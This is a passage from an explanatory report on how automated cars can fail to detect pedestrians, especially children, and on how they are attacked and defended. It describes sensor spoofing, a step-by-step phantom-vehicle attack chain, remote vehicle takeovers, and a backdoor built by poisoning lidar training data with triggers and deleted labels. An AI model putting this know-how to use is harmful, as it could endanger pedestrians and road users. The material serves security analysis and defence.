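A short memory can still help. If a car at 25 mph detects someone standing in its lane 30 m ahead, and its tracker remembers that person for three seconds without detecting them again, it will still be tracking them when the car reaches them. An attacker would then have to hide the person from the beginning, for example with a sign. If the person starts or stops walking during those three seconds, the tracker's estimate of their position could easily be wrong by several metres.

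Trackers can also lose an object much sooner. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. After half a second of the wrong label, the tracker had discarded the car's track and its history, and the prediction software had too little data on the new track to predict where the car would go. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar flaw, which took effect when its label for a person kept changing. An attacker may therefore not need to hide a pedestrian from the system, because repeated mislabelling could be enough to erase the pedestrian's tracking history.

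A safer form of memory would record that somebody is nearby without relying on an exact position. If a child disappeared behind a van, the car could drive slowly until it had detected the child again or passed every place the child could have reached. The area the child could have reached grows every second, so on a busy street the car might hardly move. A false pedestrian would also slow the car for longer, for the same reason that sign memory helps appearing attacks.

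### From a false reading to a collision

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph of how each kind of attack could lead to physical harm. The graph starts with an attack on a sensor, continues through errors in detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and ends with an outcome such as a collision or sudden braking. Each link has a condition, such as the error lasting several frames or the car giving the attacked sensor more weight than the others.

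One of their examples starts with false lidar points that the detector reports as a vehicle ahead. If the false vehicle is very close, the planner brakes hard, but it is difficult to make a convincing object appear within 5 m of a modern lidar. A more practical route starts farther away:

1. The attacker makes the false vehicle move over several scans.
2. The tracker links the detections and calculates a speed.
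3. The prediction software extends the movement into the car's path.
4. The planner brakes hard to avoid a collision with a vehicle that doesn't exist.

Here tracking and prediction, which often correct errors, make the false object more dangerous than it was when the detector first reported it.

Hiding a pedestrian can lead to a collision in fewer steps, but the attack has to work in nearly every frame, as with printed patches. Zhang and colleagues consider an attack reliable from frame to frame only if it works in at least 90% of frames. Most success rates in the laboratory studies of cameras are below 90%, although not all of these studies measure success by frame.

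Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the review had been tested with sensor fusion. We don't know whether a second sensor would have stopped the other 55, so their published success rates can't be applied to a car with several kinds of sensor. A second sensor might not stop an attack, since some fusion methods discard whatever the lidar misses.

Whether an attack works also depends on the details of the driving software. Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, doesn't predict the movement of objects that are barely moving. One published attack creates small errors in the detected position of a parked car so that the prediction software expects the car to pull out. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would never make that prediction. A researcher who connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without such a rule could report a danger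 that the complete software doesn't have.

The graph organises expert judgement and can't give the probability of a collision. Fifteen security researchers each checked the analysis of a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53% were satisfied with how it represents uncertainty.

### Lane markings, phantoms and speed signs

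Researchers tested individual commercial cars several years before Wang and colleagues did. Most of these tests made a car detect something false, which is probably easier than hiding something real, judging by the formulas.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road led a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. This defence doesn't apply to a car with nobody at the wheel, and it assumes that a driver has enough time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites later research in which altered road surfaces caused lane-centring systems to steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

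In the test most relevant to pedestrians, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*) projected a picture of a person, or "phantom", onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X. The car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. They also made a Tesla stop in the road by showing a stop sign for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen.

The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a flat image as a person. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy of braking for anything the camera detected. If so, the policy helps protect real pedestrians, who often return weak radar echoes. A car that waited for radar to confirm each person would ignore more phantoms but probably hit more people.

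According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers said Mobileye had told them there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" after its driver-assistance camera displayed projected road signs as real. Mobileye argued that the system had correctly recognised an image of a sign. This argument is reasonable for an image that would also fool a person, but weaker for a sign that appears for a tenth of a second. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that this was long enough to fool the system but short enough for many people to miss.

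Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car whose settings the researchers had changed. The researchers had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs, but said this did not affect the car's braking for the phantom person.

The security company McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85 mph. With one version of Tesla's cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards the false limit. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) says that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee reported that the testers braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

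Mobileye suggested that a person could misread the altered sign too, and said that automated cars would also use other data, such as maps. Tesla said it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. It did not appear to be vulnerable, but the testing was very limited.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because carmakers have since replaced the cameras and the software. Wang and colleagues tested newer cars, but these were production models with driver assistance. None of the tests involved a driverless taxi or tried to hide a real person from a commercial car. The closest experiment was the lidar test in the previous section, in which a small vehicle running Autoware drove into an inflatable SUV.

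### Driving models trained end to end

End-to-end driving models, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their survey, may have no separate tracker to correct a brief error. They are best tested in a closed loop, where each steering or braking decision changes what the sensors receive next. *AD²* describes research on attacks in these conditions as very limited.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on several end-to-end planners using recorded driving data. In one recording, the collision rate for two of the planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but this could represent an increase from just one collision to two in six scenes. The result across all the recordings is more informative, with the share of cases in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8%.

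Another planner, trained on deliberately varied images, resisted the patches better but remained highly vulnerable when the attacker could alter the whole image digitally. The patches mostly caused frontal collisions, the kind most likely to injure a pedestrian ahead. No patch made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way in the single recording.

In one example from *CHAI* (2025), a driving system based on a vision-language model decided to brake at a junction where people were crossing. When the researchers added a sign with misleading text, the system chose to turn left, towards the pedestrians. The system still identified the pedestrians in its reasoning, so a better detector would not have helped.

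Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, ran closed-loop tests in a driving simulator with Transfuser++, a research model. They put patterns on pedestrians' clothes meant to make the car detect a stop sign and halt. With one pedestrian, the pattern pushed the model towards detecting a stop sign but did not stop the car in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still also failed to stop it. When two pedestrians walked alongside the car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in up to half the runs. The researchers conclude that an error has to persist to affect the car's behaviour, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' analysis of conventional systems.

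An unnecessary stop seldom endangers people on the pavement, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study that tried to make a related model, Transfuser, speed up and hit a pedestrian wearing the pattern. They call that test unrealistic because the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car. An attacker would seldom find a victim in that position, but the car most needs to stop for a person standing in its lane, and the ten failed runs with a single pedestrian at the roadside don't cover that case.

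## Intrusion through software and networks

An attacker who breaks into a car's software doesn't have to deceive its sensors. Most new cars exchange data with their maker over the mobile network, and driverless taxis also depend on company servers for trips, updates and help from remote staff. An attacker could get in through any of these connections, or through anything the company gets from outside, including software and training data.

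| Way in | Normal purpose | What an intruder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics unit | Connects the car to the mobile network | Reach the internal network that carries braking and steering commands |
| Apps and company accounts | Let owners and staff locate, unlock and start cars | Give the same commands, or send a fleet's taxis to the wrong place |
| Update server | Sends new software to the cars | Change the detector or planner in every car |
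| Remote-assistance link | Lets staff answer a car's questions | Send false answers or block true ones |
| Supplier's software | Runs in cars of several brands | Use the same flaw against all of them |
| Training data | Teaches the detector what to detect | Teach it to miss chosen objects |

An intruder would gain the most control over perception through the update server, where a small change, such as a higher detection threshold, could be enough to make cars miss pedestrians. To prevent tampering, carmakers digitally sign their updates, and the car rejects software without a valid signature. An intruder would therefore need to reach the server and also get a false update signed.

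A sensor attack endangers people in one place, but a bad update can affect a whole fleet. A fleet driving four million miles a week covers about 24,000 miles an hour. Waymo's school-bus fault, which involved no attacker, reached most of its cars in a single routine release. Companies can limit this risk by updating a few cars first, although that wouldn't catch a malicious change designed to take effect later.

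### The Jeep takeover of 2015

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist from *Wired* drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They hacked in through the entertainment system and cut the engine's power to the wheels. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only in reverse at low speed.

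Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the mobile operator blocked the researchers' route into the cars. The Jeep was not automated, and its driver had agreed to take part. But the demonstration showed that a remote intruder could stop a driver from braking, which would be just as dangerous for a pedestrian ahead as a failure to detect them.

### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

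More than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from external apps, websites and cloud services, according to research described in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026).

In January 2025, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah reported a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service that exposed customers' accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An intruder could have located a car, locked or unlocked it, and started or stopped it (Alger, 2025, *Vulnerability discovered in Subaru’s connected vehicle service*). Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, according to Security Affairs. Later that year, another researcher found flaws in an unnamed carmaker's dealer website that could have let hackers break into customers' cars remotely (Slashdot, *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars*).

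Curry and Shah published another case on November 7, 2026. Shah's *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026) describes it without naming the carmaker. Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores exploram falha para destravar e dar partida em carros à distância* (2026) reports that the flaw affected two large carmakers and let someone unlock cars and start their engines remotely. The researchers tested it only on their own cars and those of consenting owners, and both companies have fixed it.

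Suppliers can introduce similar weaknesses. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes a flaw in a security device fitted to at least 2.2 million cars of several brands. The flaw allowed strangers within Bluetooth range to unlock the doors or immobilise the engine. The supplier released a fix on July 20, 2026.

These flaws would mostly have helped thieves and stalkers. Starting a parked car's engine remotely doesn't make the car drive off. In April 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive demonstrated a more serious danger to people on the road when it remotely turned the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf. SecurityWeek called this a "physical takeover".

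Researchers also demonstrate previously unknown flaws for prize money at Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo. The 2025 contest paid $886,250 for 49 flaws (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results*, 2025), and the 2026 contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The number of flaws depends on who enters and which products they choose, so the increase doesn't mean that cars became less secure.

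Many of the targets were chargers and entertainment systems. One team took control of a Tesla's entertainment system, but SC Media reports that this required a USB connection, so an attacker would have to get into the car. Entertainment systems don't detect pedestrians or control the brakes, but how well a carmaker separates them from the systems that do still matters, because the Jeep takeover began in the car's entertainment system.

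### Outages, vandalism and pranks

Robotaxi fleets have had several large disruptions, none known to have been caused by an intruder. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo's cars can cross junctions without working lights on their own, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that they overwhelmed the system, according to The Next Web (2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the mobile network was also down.

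The Next Web says that dozens of cars stopped in place. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, describes a fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocking roads and impeding emergency vehicles. A city official complained that police and other emergency staff had to move the cars themselves. Waymo later updated its software.

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", reported no injuries and said the cause was still under investigation, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) mentions reports of at least three accidents. Gioino writes that China suspended new permits for automated driving a few weeks later.

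Stopping protects a pedestrian directly in front of a car, but a hundred stopped cars can delay ambulances and cause collisions on fast roads. Both outages show what an intruder might achieve by disabling a fleet's servers or communications without altering any car's software.

Some people have deliberately disrupted self-driving cars without hacking them. In 2023, activists stopped individual robotaxis by placing objects on their bonnets. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed, spray-painted and burned at least six Waymo cars, and the company suspended its service downtown. In a prank the same year, a San Francisco programmer, Riley Walz, arranged for about 50 people to order Waymo taxis to one dead-end street at the same time.

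Criminals may be interested in more than vandalism. VicOne's *Beyond the Vehicle* reports that people on underground forums discuss access to robotaxi services and the role of remote staff. VicOne sells car security, so it has a financial interest in the threat, and forum discussions don't show that anyone can break into these systems.

### No known attack on a pedestrian

As of early December 2026, no malicious attack through software or sensors is publicly known to have caused an automated car to hit a pedestrian. Researchers carried out the takeovers and unlockings described above as demonstrations.

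An attack could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. Projected light leaves no trace, an intruder might alter a car's records, and the company usually holds those records. However, investigators attributed the Tempe and San Francisco crashes to design faults and human errors. Waymo's cars had only seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271 million miles, so there are few cases in which an attack could have gone unnoticed. Most criminals also gain more from stealing a car than from making it crash.

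The clean record covers a period when driverless taxis were rare and operated in few cities. It is reassuring about what attackers have done so far, but it doesn't show what a capable attacker could do.

### Hidden triggers in training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a car's detector long before the car is on the road. A backdoored model works normally until it is given an input containing a particular trigger, then makes the mistake the attacker chose. The attacker needs access only to some of the developer's training data, not to the model itself.

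Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, tested this on lidar detectors. They took public driving data and digitally added a trigger to some of the vehicles in it. For a disappearance attack, they also deleted those vehicles' boxes from the labels, so the training data in effect told the detector that nothing was there. Training then looks for the weights that give the smallest total error on both kinds of data:

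best weights = arg min over θ of E[L(f(x), y)] + E[L(f(x′), y\*)]

Here f is the detector with weights θ, and L measures its error. The first average covers unaltered scans x with correct labels y, and the second covers altered scans x′ with false labels y\*. The trigger appears only in the altered scans, so the detector can keep both averages low by detecting ordinary vehicles but not those with the trigger.

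Chaturvedi and colleagues then attached a real trigger to a vehicle and recorded it with a lidar and a camera. In the disappearance attack, one lidar-only detector missed 95% of the vehicles with the trigger, and a detector that combined lidar with a camera missed 58%. The 93.5% success rate they report is an average over four detectors for a different attack, which shrinks the box around the vehicle. The disappearance results matter more for safety, because a car would probably still brake for a box that is too small.

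The altered training data kept the original camera images, which may have helped the combined detector. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the camera may not explain the whole difference. Many of the study's percentages are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each is based on about 49 test cases, although the team collected about 500 recordings.

The team got these results by altering 15% of the training scans, or about 560 of 3,712. When it altered only 5%, or about 190 scans, the shrinking attack still worked 65% to 70% of the time. An attacker would find it hard to alter even 5% of the scans at a company that trains on its own recordings, unless the attacker worked for the company or for a contractor that labels its data. Developers who rely on public datasets are more exposed.

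Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The altered detectors scored about 90 out of 100 for average precision on data without the trigger, and a fleet could drive millions of miles without encountering it. A backdoor can also be activated by accident. Similar-looking objects without the surface the team had designed still activated it about half the time.

The team hid only vehicles, so the 95% success rate may not hold for pedestrians. Missing labels could also make a detector worse at finding people even when no trigger is present. Children would be particularly at risk, because driving data contain so few of them that even a few missing labels could matter.

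### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

The main legal response outside the United States is UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020. In the European Union it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must first show the authorities that it has a system for managing cybersecurity risks, from design until the cars are off the road. It must then show that it has applied this system to each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on company servers and software updates.

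The United States does not apply the regulation, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, includes a method for assessing threats. Engineers identify something worth protecting (an asset), the damage an attack on it could do, and the steps an attacker would have to take. They rate the attack's impact and feasibility, combine the two ratings into a risk from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept it.

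The remote-assistance link makes a useful example. Waymo says its remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, "provide guidance", according to Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. A simple assessment of two threats to such a link might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Step | False answer | Blocked link |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Accuracy of the answers that reach the car | Availability of remote staff |
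| Damage | Car passes a stopped school bus and hits a child | Many cars stop and block an ambulance |
| Attack path | Misuse of a worker's account | Disruption of the servers or network |
| Impact | Severe | Major |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium |
| Risk | 3 | 3 |
| Treatment | Reduce: the car stays stopped if an answer conflicts with its sensors | Reduce: the car can handle more situations alone or pull over safely |

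The damage in both columns is realistic because similar failures have already happened without an attacker. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. During the San Francisco blackout, cars were left waiting for staff.

Feasibility depends on the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity that an attacker needs. The table rates feasibility as low because an outsider would have to take over an account and answer just when a car sent a query about a bus. A dishonest employee would find it much easier, and a medium rating would raise the risk to 4. Rating a blocked ambulance as severe, since the delay could kill the patient, would also raise the risk to 4. Two competent teams could therefore reach different results for the same link.

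Approval under the regulation shows that a carmaker looks for such threats, but it does not show that its cars are hard to break into. ISO/SAE 21434 focuses on the electronics in the vehicle, and its formal scope excludes outside systems such as company servers, even though many of the recent flaws were in websites and apps.

### US limits on Chinese and Russian software

A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars Chinese and Russian companies from supplying software for automated driving or for a car's outside connections. The ban on sales starts with model year 2027, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. From that model year, carmakers with close enough ties to China or Russia can't sell connected cars in the US, even cars they build there.

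DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that software written before March 17, 2026 is exempt as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control alters it afterwards. This could make old code harder to maintain, because the code loses its exemption if the original Chinese developer repairs a security flaw. To keep using the code, the carmaker needs either another developer to make the repair or special permission from BIS. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford has asked for permission to keep importing a Lincoln SUV built in China.

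Limits on hardware follow in model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year. They cover equipment that connects the car to outside networks, but not sensors such as lidar.

Congress may soon go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Four lawmakers announced an agreement on the bill in early December 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The draft also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea and would take effect in stages from January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). The ban would last until at least 2042 (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The House was due to vote the week after the announcement,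 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Neither chamber had passed the bill when IANS reported the agreement (*US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026).

The bill's sponsors also want to protect American carmakers from cheaper competitors, so it is only partly a security measure. Restricting suppliers makes sense if the main worry is that a foreign government could order a company to misuse its access to cars, but it does little about accidental flaws, which can occur in any company's code. Neither the current rule nor the bill would have kept the Jeep or Subaru's connected cars off the market.

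## Experiments on defences and on detecting children better

Developers can try to reduce accidental misses with better training images, extra sensors, or slower driving where a child may be hidden. They can try to defend against attacks by training the detector on altered images, checking its output for inconsistencies, or using a method with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have tested many of these remedies only on vehicles or on pedestrians in general, so it is often unclear how much they would help children.

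### More training images

*Age Should Not Matter* (2022) measured how well detectors find children and adults. The team used an existing detector to label people in a large collection of photographs, then trained a new detector with these added labels. They fine-tuned and tested the new detector on a set of 902 photographs with age labels. The extra training data reduced the miss rate by up to 3.9 percentage points for children and 0.4 for adults. The gap between the two groups fell from about 6 to 9 points to about 4 to 6, depending on the training settings.

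The added photographs showed people of all ages, so the experiment doesn't show what adding only images of children would do. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021), reported improvements of up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. More data helped every group in both versions, but only the later version found a clear extra benefit for children.

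The 2022 team also tried to correct the shortage of children in the training set by adding mirror images of those already in it. With two of three training settings, this lowered the miss rate for adults and left the rate for children unchanged. The team concluded that the shortage was not the main cause of the gap. That conclusion goes too far, because a mirror image shows the same child in the same clothes and posture. Adding new photographs of different children would be a better test.

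Image size had a clearer effect. The detector shrinks every photograph to a fixed size before processing it, and at 150 by 150 pixels its miss rate for children was very high. Enlarging the input to 600 by 600 reduced misses substantially, but each image takes more computing because it has four times as many pixels as the usual 300 by 300.

The team didn't report false alarms, so some of the improvement could have come from a less selective detector.

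### Synthetic pedestrians, thermal cameras and hidden bodies

Developers can't safely stage thousands of scenes in which children run into traffic. *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023) gives children playing in the street as an example of a scene that real data often lack. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) used a game engine to create images of rare, dangerous situations and trained a model to pick out the realistic ones.

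Training on synthetic images can improve pedestrian detection. *MixedPeds* (2017) reports that detectors trained on computer-generated people placed in real street scenes did 5% to 13% better than general-purpose detectors. *ParGANDA* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which training only on synthetic images gave 10% better accuracy on a real-world benchmark than training only on real images. None of these figures is specific to children. Developers can choose the age of every synthetic pedestrian, so they could easily compare detectors trained with and without synthetic children by testing both on images of real children.

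Thermal cameras record heat, so they don't need street lighting. *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images* compares two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector at night, one trained on colour images and the other on thermal images. Averaged over several false-alarm rates, the miss rate was 80.56% for the colour version and 44.88% for the thermal version. The colour version may have been a weak baseline, since Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN missed only 7.3% of adults at night, although they used a different measure and included only clearly visible people. Thermal cameras can't detect a child behind a van, and children still appear smaller than adults.

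Another option is to give small or partly hidden pedestrians more weight in training. If an error on a half-hidden person counts three times as much as an error on a fully visible one, training will adjust the detector more to avoid the first kind of error. Researchers have reduced misses of partly hidden pedestrians by making better use of such examples. This should help children, whom parked cars often hide, but only results broken down by age can confirm this. A detector trained to recognise a person from a head above a bonnet may also mistake more objects for people.

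### Slowing down before a child appears

No detector can find a child who is completely out of view, but the car can drive slowly enough to stop if one appears. The stopping-distance formula from the first section can be rearranged to give the highest safe speed:

highest speed = a × (√(t² + 2d ÷ a) − t)

Here d is the distance at which a child could appear, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², as before, a car can travel at about 20 mph if a child could appear 10 m ahead, but only 12.5 mph if the distance is 5 m.

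At 12.5 mph, a car takes 18 seconds to pass 100 m of parked cars, compared with 9 seconds at 25 mph. The extra nine seconds are a small delay outside a school at drop-off time, but few passengers would accept them on every street with parked cars. The car therefore has to estimate where children are likely to be, using its map, the time of day and clues such as a queue of parents' cars. An error in that estimate would cause either needless delay or too little caution.

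### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images:

best weights = arg min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

As in the backdoor formula, f is the detector with weights θ, and L measures its error on image x with correct labels y. For each image, the software searches within a set limit for the alteration δ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If the search takes ten rounds of calculation, each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The finished detector runs at its normal speed, so this defence doesn't delay braking.

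The main weakness is that the detector learns to resist only the attacks its developers thought of. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that such a model can still fail against a new kind of attack. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns using knowledge of the defence. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues say that adaptive attacks remain a significant problem for defences that improve the model itself, and that many of these defences offer no guarantee.

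### Checks over time and the cost of waiting

Tracking software that accepts an object only after repeated detections can filter out brief attacks and ghost detections, but it can take a long time to register a person the detector often misses.

Suppose a car responds only after it has detected an object in k consecutive frames. If it detects the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the average wait is:

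average number of frames = (1 − pᵏ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pᵏ)

With the average miss rates that Li and colleagues found, p is about 0.56 for a child and 0.76 for an adult. At ten frames per second, a rule of three consecutive frames has these effects:

| | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for one detection | 0.18 s | 0.13 s |
| Average wait for three in a row | 1.07 s | 0.53 s |
| Extra distance travelled at 25 mph | 10 m | 4.5 m |

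The rule takes more than twice as long for a child as for an adult, because every miss restarts the count. Applying the same check to everyone can therefore widen the gap between children and adults. These figures are only illustrative, since real misses aren't independent. A looser rule, such as three detections in any five frames, would shorten the wait but let more false objects through.

The car can brake gently while it waits. If it slows at 2 m/s² during those extra 0.89 seconds and then brakes hard, it stops about 3.4 m sooner than if it had kept its speed during the wait. Uber's software in Tempe instead delayed all braking for a second.

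In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues added a memory module to one lidar detector. The module estimates which spaces should be occupied and compares each new scan with that estimate. At best, it reduced the success rate of attacks that hid vehicles from 86.8% to 82.3%. When the attack removed every point in the targeted area, the rate stayed at 99.9%. In five of six settings, the module made the detector more likely to accept a false vehicle, with the largest increase from 24.4% to 30.2%. The team did not redesign the attacks to beat the module, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

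### Checking lidar scans against physics

A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty shadow behind it in the scan. If the lidar records points inside the shadow of a detected car, the car may be fake. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that researchers have built checks on this principle, and others that test whether an object moves in a physically plausible way. They consider consistency checks most effective outdoors, where the surroundings provide many features to compare.

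Such a check may wrongly reject a real child. A small, distant body returns few points and leaves a narrow shadow, so it can resemble a poor forgery. A child who suddenly runs out from behind a van may also fail a test based on smooth movement.

When an attack hides a real person, the software has to detect that something is missing, because there is no false object to examine. The attacks simulated in *ATLAS* removed nearly all the points from a wedge at least 3.5 m across at a distance of 20 m. A gap that wide should be detectable, especially if the road surface disappears along with the person. The car could then treat the area as unknown instead of empty, and slow down. Dark or mirror-like surfaces also return few points, so some of these gaps would be false alarms.

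### Comparing sensors

Zhou and colleagues altered recorded data from one sensor at a time to test two detectors that combine camera and radar. The strongest vertical blur reduced both detectors' scores by about 25%. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the scores by less than 3%.

Blur probably reduced detection in front of the car by much more than the roughly 25% drop in the overall scores. The team blurred only the front camera, one of six around the car in nuScenes, the dataset they used. Under most kinds of blur, both detectors' scores levelled off at about three quarters of the original, however much stronger the blur became. One explanation is that the detectors had stopped finding almost anything in the front image but were still finding objects in the other five.

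The radar did little to compensate because these designs generally use the camera to propose objects and discard radar points that match no proposal. The test is relevant to accidental blurring as well as attacks, since some of the blurs imitate dirt on a lens. The team reported no separate results for pedestrians. They didn't tailor the blurs to either detector, so a tailored attack could need less distortion.

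In *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, Duke University researcher Spencer Hallyburton recommends checking lidar against pairs of overlapping cameras. Hallyburton adds that nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the cameras and lidar agree, or for choosing what the car should do if they don't.

### Proving that a patch can't hide someone

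A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including an adaptive attack by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, developed one against patches that hide objects from a camera. It works with an ordinary detector and doesn't need to know where the patch is:

1. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image in two.
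2. It masks one side of a line, runs the detector on the other side, and then does the reverse. The 60 lines produce 120 masked images.
3. It also runs the detector on the whole image and compares all the boxes. It deletes a box from a masked image if a box from the whole image covers more than 60% of it.
4. It merges the remaining boxes and adds them to those from the whole image.

If a patch is to the left of a pedestrian, at least one vertical line will usually pass between them. Masking everything to the left of that line removes the whole patch, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds on the right, whatever the patch looks like.

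The proof must also show that step 3 can't delete the pedestrian. Suppose the detector draws a box of 1,000 pixels on a masked image without the patch, and 200 of those pixels are outside the pedestrian's true box. The software deletes this box only if another box covers more than 600 of its pixels. At most 200 of them can be outside the true box, so the other box must cover more than 400 pixels of the pedestrian's area:

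guaranteed overlap > 0.6 × 1,000 − 200 = 400 pixels

Either the original box or another box on the pedestrian remains. To certify an object, the researchers repeat this check for every position the patch could take. If the check fails for even one position, they don't certify the object, even if no attacker knows a pattern that would hide it.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a public set of driving images, with one square patch covering 1% of the image. The table gives the share of objects they could certify and compares it with *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier defence that guarantees either a detection or an alert:

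| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 8.3% |
| On the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to a patch on someone's clothes, and only 10.3% of objects there have a guarantee. The figures combine cars, cyclists and pedestrians. On another dataset, Xiang and colleagues found that larger objects were easier to certify, so the rate for children is probably lower.

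Part of the difficulty comes from defining the patch as a share of the image. On the 640 by 480 camera used earlier, a square covering 1% of the image is about 55 pixels high, as tall as a 1.1 m child appears from 20 m away. No camera-only defence can detect a child behind a patch that covers the whole body. A 30 cm patch on someone 14.5 m away would cover 0.14% of that image, but at 4 m it would cover 1.8%. Certifying against a patch of fixed physical size would be more informative about patches worn on clothing.

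The guarantee is also modest, because a box that touches any part of the object counts as a detection, even if it is too small to show the car where the person is. The guarantee covers one patch in one image, and doesn't cover false objects or attacks on lidar. With two patches of half the size, on a different dataset, the researchers could certify only 5.1% of objects with a patch on them.

ObjectSeeker only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, lowering average precision on KITTI from 93.2% to 92.9%. Its bigger drawback is the computing it requires, because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Even with only ten lines in each direction, one graphics processor took 0.77 seconds per image. A car at 25 mph travels 8.6 m in that time. With eight processors and smaller images, the time fell to 0.04 seconds.

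*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents ObjectSeeker as a defence for driving. Newer certified methods include *CertMask* (2025), *PatchDEMUX* (2025) and the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025). These methods protect classifiers, which label an image without locating the people in it, so their certified rates don't apply to pedestrian detection.

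### Monitors and unnecessary stops

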